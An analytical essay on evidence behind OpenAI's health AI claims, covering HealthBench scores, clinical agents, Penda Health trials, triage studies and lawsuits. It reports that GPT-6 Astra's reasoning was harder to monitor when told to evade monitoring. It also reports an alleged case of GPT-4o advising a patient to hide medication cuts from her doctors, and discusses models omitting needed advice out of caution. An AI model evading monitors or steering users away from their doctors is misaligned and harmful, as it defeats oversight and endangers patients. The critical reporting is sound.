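The monitors also look for "possible" problems, so they will sometimes flag a correct statement and miss a false one. Interpreting the 71% requires knowing how often physicians agree with the monitors, and whether the monitors or the mix of questions changed during those two months. A count of factual problems may not capture omissions, such as when an answer says only true things about indigestion but doesn't mention that the symptoms might be a heart attack.

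The fall is probably real, since OpenAI had just released a new default model and a 71% drop is unlikely to be noise at this volume. It shows that OpenAI's models improved quickly by OpenAI's own measure, but not how often they are wrong.

### HealthBench Professional and GPT-6

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT in July to turn a general question-and-answer tool into a more personalised health companion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Connected records supply missing context, but they also introduce a new kind of mistake. OpenAI warned that a record may still list a drug the user has stopped taking. A model that would once have asked about medication may now rely on an outdated list. OpenAI said physicians had tested the feature extensively with connected data, but the announcement gave no results.

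The performance claim in July was that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its clinician-focused test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, gave these scores:

| Model | Company | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1% |
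| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1% |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, which should reduce the advantage that long answers had on the original HealthBench. The 63.4% is not comparable with GPT-5's 46.2%, because the questions and the scoring are different.

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI substituted an answer from the lower-scoring Opus 5, which may help explain why Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5 by only 2.5 points. On the original HealthBench, changing the grader moved o3's score by nine points, so a lead this small could depend on the choice of grader. OpenAI also reported each model's best score across reasoning effort levels, and it offered GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers, so the top score doesn't reflect the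 performance free users get.

### What "99% safe" means in a hospital

In the autumn, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a connection to Epic, a system that hospitals use to store patients' electronic records. Physicians judged the model's responses in 27 kinds of clinical task, such as reviewing medications or preparing for a visit, and rated them safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. In a separate evaluation using five healthcare data sources, physicians rated the accuracy of more than 93% of responses as "good" or better for each source.

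OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from 16 November, introduced agents that operate healthcare software. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, explains that they click and type in existing records systems and insurers' websites. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra read a child's fracture notes and weight log, then drafted a message giving the caregiver ibuprofen instructions and a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned until a clinician could approve them.

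Reviewers gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% safety rating over 325 tasks, and physicians called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. If 99% means that three tasks were unsafe, the true unsafe rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.7%. At the upper end, a clinic that gave the agent 100 inbox tasks a day would get two or three unsafe drafts. Clinicians who read the drafts carefully might catch these before they reached patients, but people tend to read less carefully after a long run of good drafts.

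### How health enters training

Singhal says that OpenAI includes health at every major stage of training. The company's announcements support only the weaker claim that some of its training covers health. In January it said that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". In June it described how physicians' feedback becomes criteria for judging answers, and in July it mentioned "dedicated training" for health. The announcements don't specify the stages or compare models with and without the health training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

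GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard maths problems, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1%. On HealthBench Professional it gained only 2.9 points. This suggests that large gains elsewhere don't automatically carry over to health, which fits Singhal's view that health needs its own training. Disagreements among physicians may also limit how high any model can score.

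### Research or marketing?

Health is both a research problem and an attractive market for OpenAI. Fortune described ChatGPT Health as a push to become a hub for personal health data, and the November announcement links to the sales team directly under its summary. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) found that people wanted more personalised medical help but worried about safety and privacy. A sceptic can reasonably read the health scores as advertising, since OpenAI chose the tests and published the results while launching products.

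OpenAI responds that people already bring it their health questions and that healthcare is failing them. Simo argues that the present system doesn't work for patients or doctors. Singhal's long interest in the subject suggests that the health work isn't only marketing, but the missing base rate is just as important whatever the motives.

OpenAI's health announcements warn in general terms that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but they don't report any health measure on which a new model did worse than the old one. OpenAI does publish unwelcome results on other subjects. In the GPT-6 Astra post, it reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the model was explicitly told to evade monitoring. That result matters for health too, because Singhal's optimism about oversight rests partly on monitors that can read a model's reasoning.

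## What happens when patients and clinicians use these systems?

OpenAI's tests mostly measure the quality of a model's answers, but a good answer helps only if the person reading it acts better because of it. A few studies have checked whether clinicians and patients do. The largest was at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic group whose copilot Singhal often mentions.

### A copilot in Nairobi

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's supervised internship. While the officer types, the copilot, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o in the background. A green tick means AI Consult found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

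Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow box from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025) tested the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Singhal co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze the results. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. It also ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

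A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing who had used the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

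The panel judged notes, though, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A rater reading a note can't tell whether the clinician never asked about a symptom or asked and didn't write down the answer. The biggest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where this confusion is most likely, so better record-keeping may explain some of the effect.

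Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 40% responded. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could easily explain the difference. Patients' answers are also an unreliable measure of the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

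When Penda first installed the software, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, coached people individually and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Before this push, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which matters for a team that may see five or six patients an hour.

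### Did Penda's patients do better?

In February 2026, Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that Penda's patients had seen a "statistically significant improvement in diagnosis and treatment outcomes". This is true only if "outcomes" means physicians' ratings of the notes. Labenz went further in his introduction and said patients' outcomes had improved, which the study didn't find. A month later, on OpenAI's podcast, Singhal accurately described the result as a reduction in errors.

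A later trial did measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. *Nature Medicine* published the results in summer 2026.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | January to April | April to July |
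| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | Fewer errors with the tool | No significant difference |

Treatment failure, which includes death and unresolved symptoms, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. But Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. That figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, which matters because the two groups of patients weren't spread evenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw someone with the tool and 401 saw someone without it. After the adjustment, the plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

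Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

As in the first study, independent reviewers preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another author, suggests that better reasoning might change few patients' outcomes because many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway.

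Clinicians also didn't act on much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20% and ignored 23%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Singhal told Labenz that Penda had needed "active change management", and the low uptake suggests he was right.

Singhal's story that Penda's team thought it dangerous to work without the tool is less well supported. The team had some reason to worry. In the first study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the clinician didn't have the tool and its silent version raised several red alerts. But an infant also died in the group that had the tool. It had raised red alerts recommending oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen them.

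The randomised trial began four days after the first study ended, and 51 clinicians worked without AI Consult. Among their patients, 17 died or went to hospital, compared with 14 among patients whose clinicians had the tool. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial provides no evidence that working without AI Consult was dangerous, though it was too small to rule out rare harms.

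### When the public asks

Unlike Penda's patients, who never saw the model's advice, ChatGPT's users read its advice themselves, many of them when it could affect whether they get care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a survey by the health research group KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

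*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a randomised study of this kind of use. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

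When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Most of the models' diagnostic knowledge evidently didn't reach users in conversation. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers closely read 30 of the conversations and found that users often gave incomplete or incorrect information and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, adds that users misread some answers and that the models could focus too much on a single term or respond differently to similar symptoms.

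Even with all the facts, the models chose the right action only slightly more than half the time, so poor conversation can't be the only problem. They were weak at escalation before any user got involved, and they were also weak at seeking context from users.

All three models date from 2024 and were old by the time the paper appeared. Singhal says ChatGPT now asks better follow-up questions, which is the change most likely to help here. But researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people to show that the gap had closed. A higher score for a newer model tested alone wouldn't be enough, since the old models already named conditions very well that way. HealthBench couldn't show it either, because it grades a single reply.

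Participants in the study did about as well with chatbots as with their usual sources. This is disappointing for a tool meant to provide universal access to medical expertise, but it isn't evidence that chatbots made people worse off.

### Would ChatGPT Health send you to hospital?

Two weeks later, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, a current product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the feature. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was.

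ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, but it did well on the cases in between. The model seems to have favoured intermediate advice such as "see a doctor in a day or two", which sounds prudent for almost anything. That advice wastes an appointment for someone with a cold, but the delay could kill someone with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

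Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that ChatGPT Health missed emergencies including ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, but handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. Ramaswamy said it struggled where the danger wasn't immediately obvious. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent when friends or relatives played down the symptoms.

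Medical Economics reports that in some of the missed emergencies, the model's explanation mentioned the warning signs, but the model still recommended waiting. Such mistakes might be easier to fix than those caused by missing knowledge, because a second model could compare the explanation with the advice and flag the mismatch. Singhal thinks criticising an answer is easier than producing one, which suggests that this check could work.

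Healthcare Brew (2026) reported the results alongside OpenAI's launch disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, which predates the study and doesn't address its findings. Whether to go to hospital tonight is a question about neither diagnosis nor treatment. But the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, agrees with part of Singhal's premise. He told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because so many people struggle to get care.

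### How much depends on the format

The 52% figure is less reliable than the headlines suggested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that it comes from only four of the 60 cases. Each of the four had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of the 64 responses. A single asthma case accounts for 15 of those 33 misses. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health can miss emergencies, but four cases can't establish how often it misses them in general.

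The re-analysis tested general models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus, on the same cases but varied the question format. When the models had to answer a naturally worded message with a single letter for the level of urgency, they under-triaged the four emergencies 20.8% of the time. The asthma case remained difficult in every format. Even with the original study's exact instructions, the models chose the emergency option in only 4 of 12 runs.

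Answers were harder to score when the models could write freely. Of 720 such answers, 60% made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". Asking a direct question is another way to handle missing information, and 37% of the answers contained at least one. The share was 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 17% for Claude Opus.

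HealthBench accepts such conditional advice, but a triage test that requires one level of urgency may count it as a missed emergency. Which scoring is fairer depends on the user, since the glucose advice is excellent for a diabetic with a meter at hand but almost useless for someone who has never been diagnosed.

Neither test provides much evidence about whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots rate their confidence as well as the urgency of a case. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. On this evidence, a user can't tell a dangerous answer from a good one by asking the chatbot how sure it is. The ratings were poorly calibrated, though OpenAI's efforts to teach models to express doubt may work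 better in ordinary prose than in a confidence rating.

### Two lawsuits

The two lawsuits against OpenAI involve the same behaviours, although no court has yet established what happened. If ChatGPT discouraged Scott Winters from seeking urgent care for his pulmonary embolism, it failed at escalation. It may also have failed at context-seeking, depending on whether it first asked him about things like a swollen leg or recent surgery.

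The family of the woman with epilepsy alleges that GPT-4o advised her to hide the cuts in her medication from her doctors, who could have stopped her. This would be a more serious failure of escalation. The alleged step-by-step plan for reducing her seizure drug would also be a failure to express uncertainty, because the chatbot had no basis for such confidence.

OpenAI reasonably tells users that ChatGPT doesn't replace a medical professional, but that general disclaimer doesn't address an allegation that ChatGPT itself told someone to keep information from her doctors.

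GPT-4o also powered AI Consult. At Penda, it commented on a trained clinician's notes, with Kenyan guidelines in its instructions, and the clinician could ignore it. In the alleged epilepsy case, it advised a patient directly over repeated conversations, and nobody checked its advice. The Penda results are therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe for patients to use alone.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

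Lawsuits are better at exposing bad advice than missing advice, because a plaintiff can quote what ChatGPT wrote but may never learn that it left out something important. To find omissions, researchers need to decide in advance what a good answer would contain.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures harm using real questions that physicians sent to specialists at an academic medical centre. It counts harm from both wrong and missing recommendations, and includes a "do nothing" comparison that measures the harm of taking no action. This is relevant to Singhal's argument about withheld help because a model that gives no advice would look perfectly safe on a test that counted only bad advice. Most of the serious errors the researchers found in the models' advice were omissions.

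*IatroBench* (2026) scores the two kinds of harm separately for six models. These are the averages for three of them:

| Model | Harm from omissions | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rarely gave harmful advice but more often left out something the user needed. Singhal describes this concern when he says models can be too conservative. The researchers had ranked GPT-5.2 and Opus as the most heavily safety-trained of the six models, so caution may explain some of the omissions. It can't explain them all, because Llama 4 Maverick omitted far more and also gave worse advice.

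The scores require careful interpretation because a point of harm from an omission may not be as bad as a point from wrong advice. Opus, which received the lowest omission score, also did the grading. The result for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis.

Only some omissions support Singhal's case for answering more freely. If a model refuses to discuss a dose, he would have it say more. But a model that explains asthma at length and omits the most important advice, to go to hospital, needs to get better at directing users to urgent care rather than more willing to answer.
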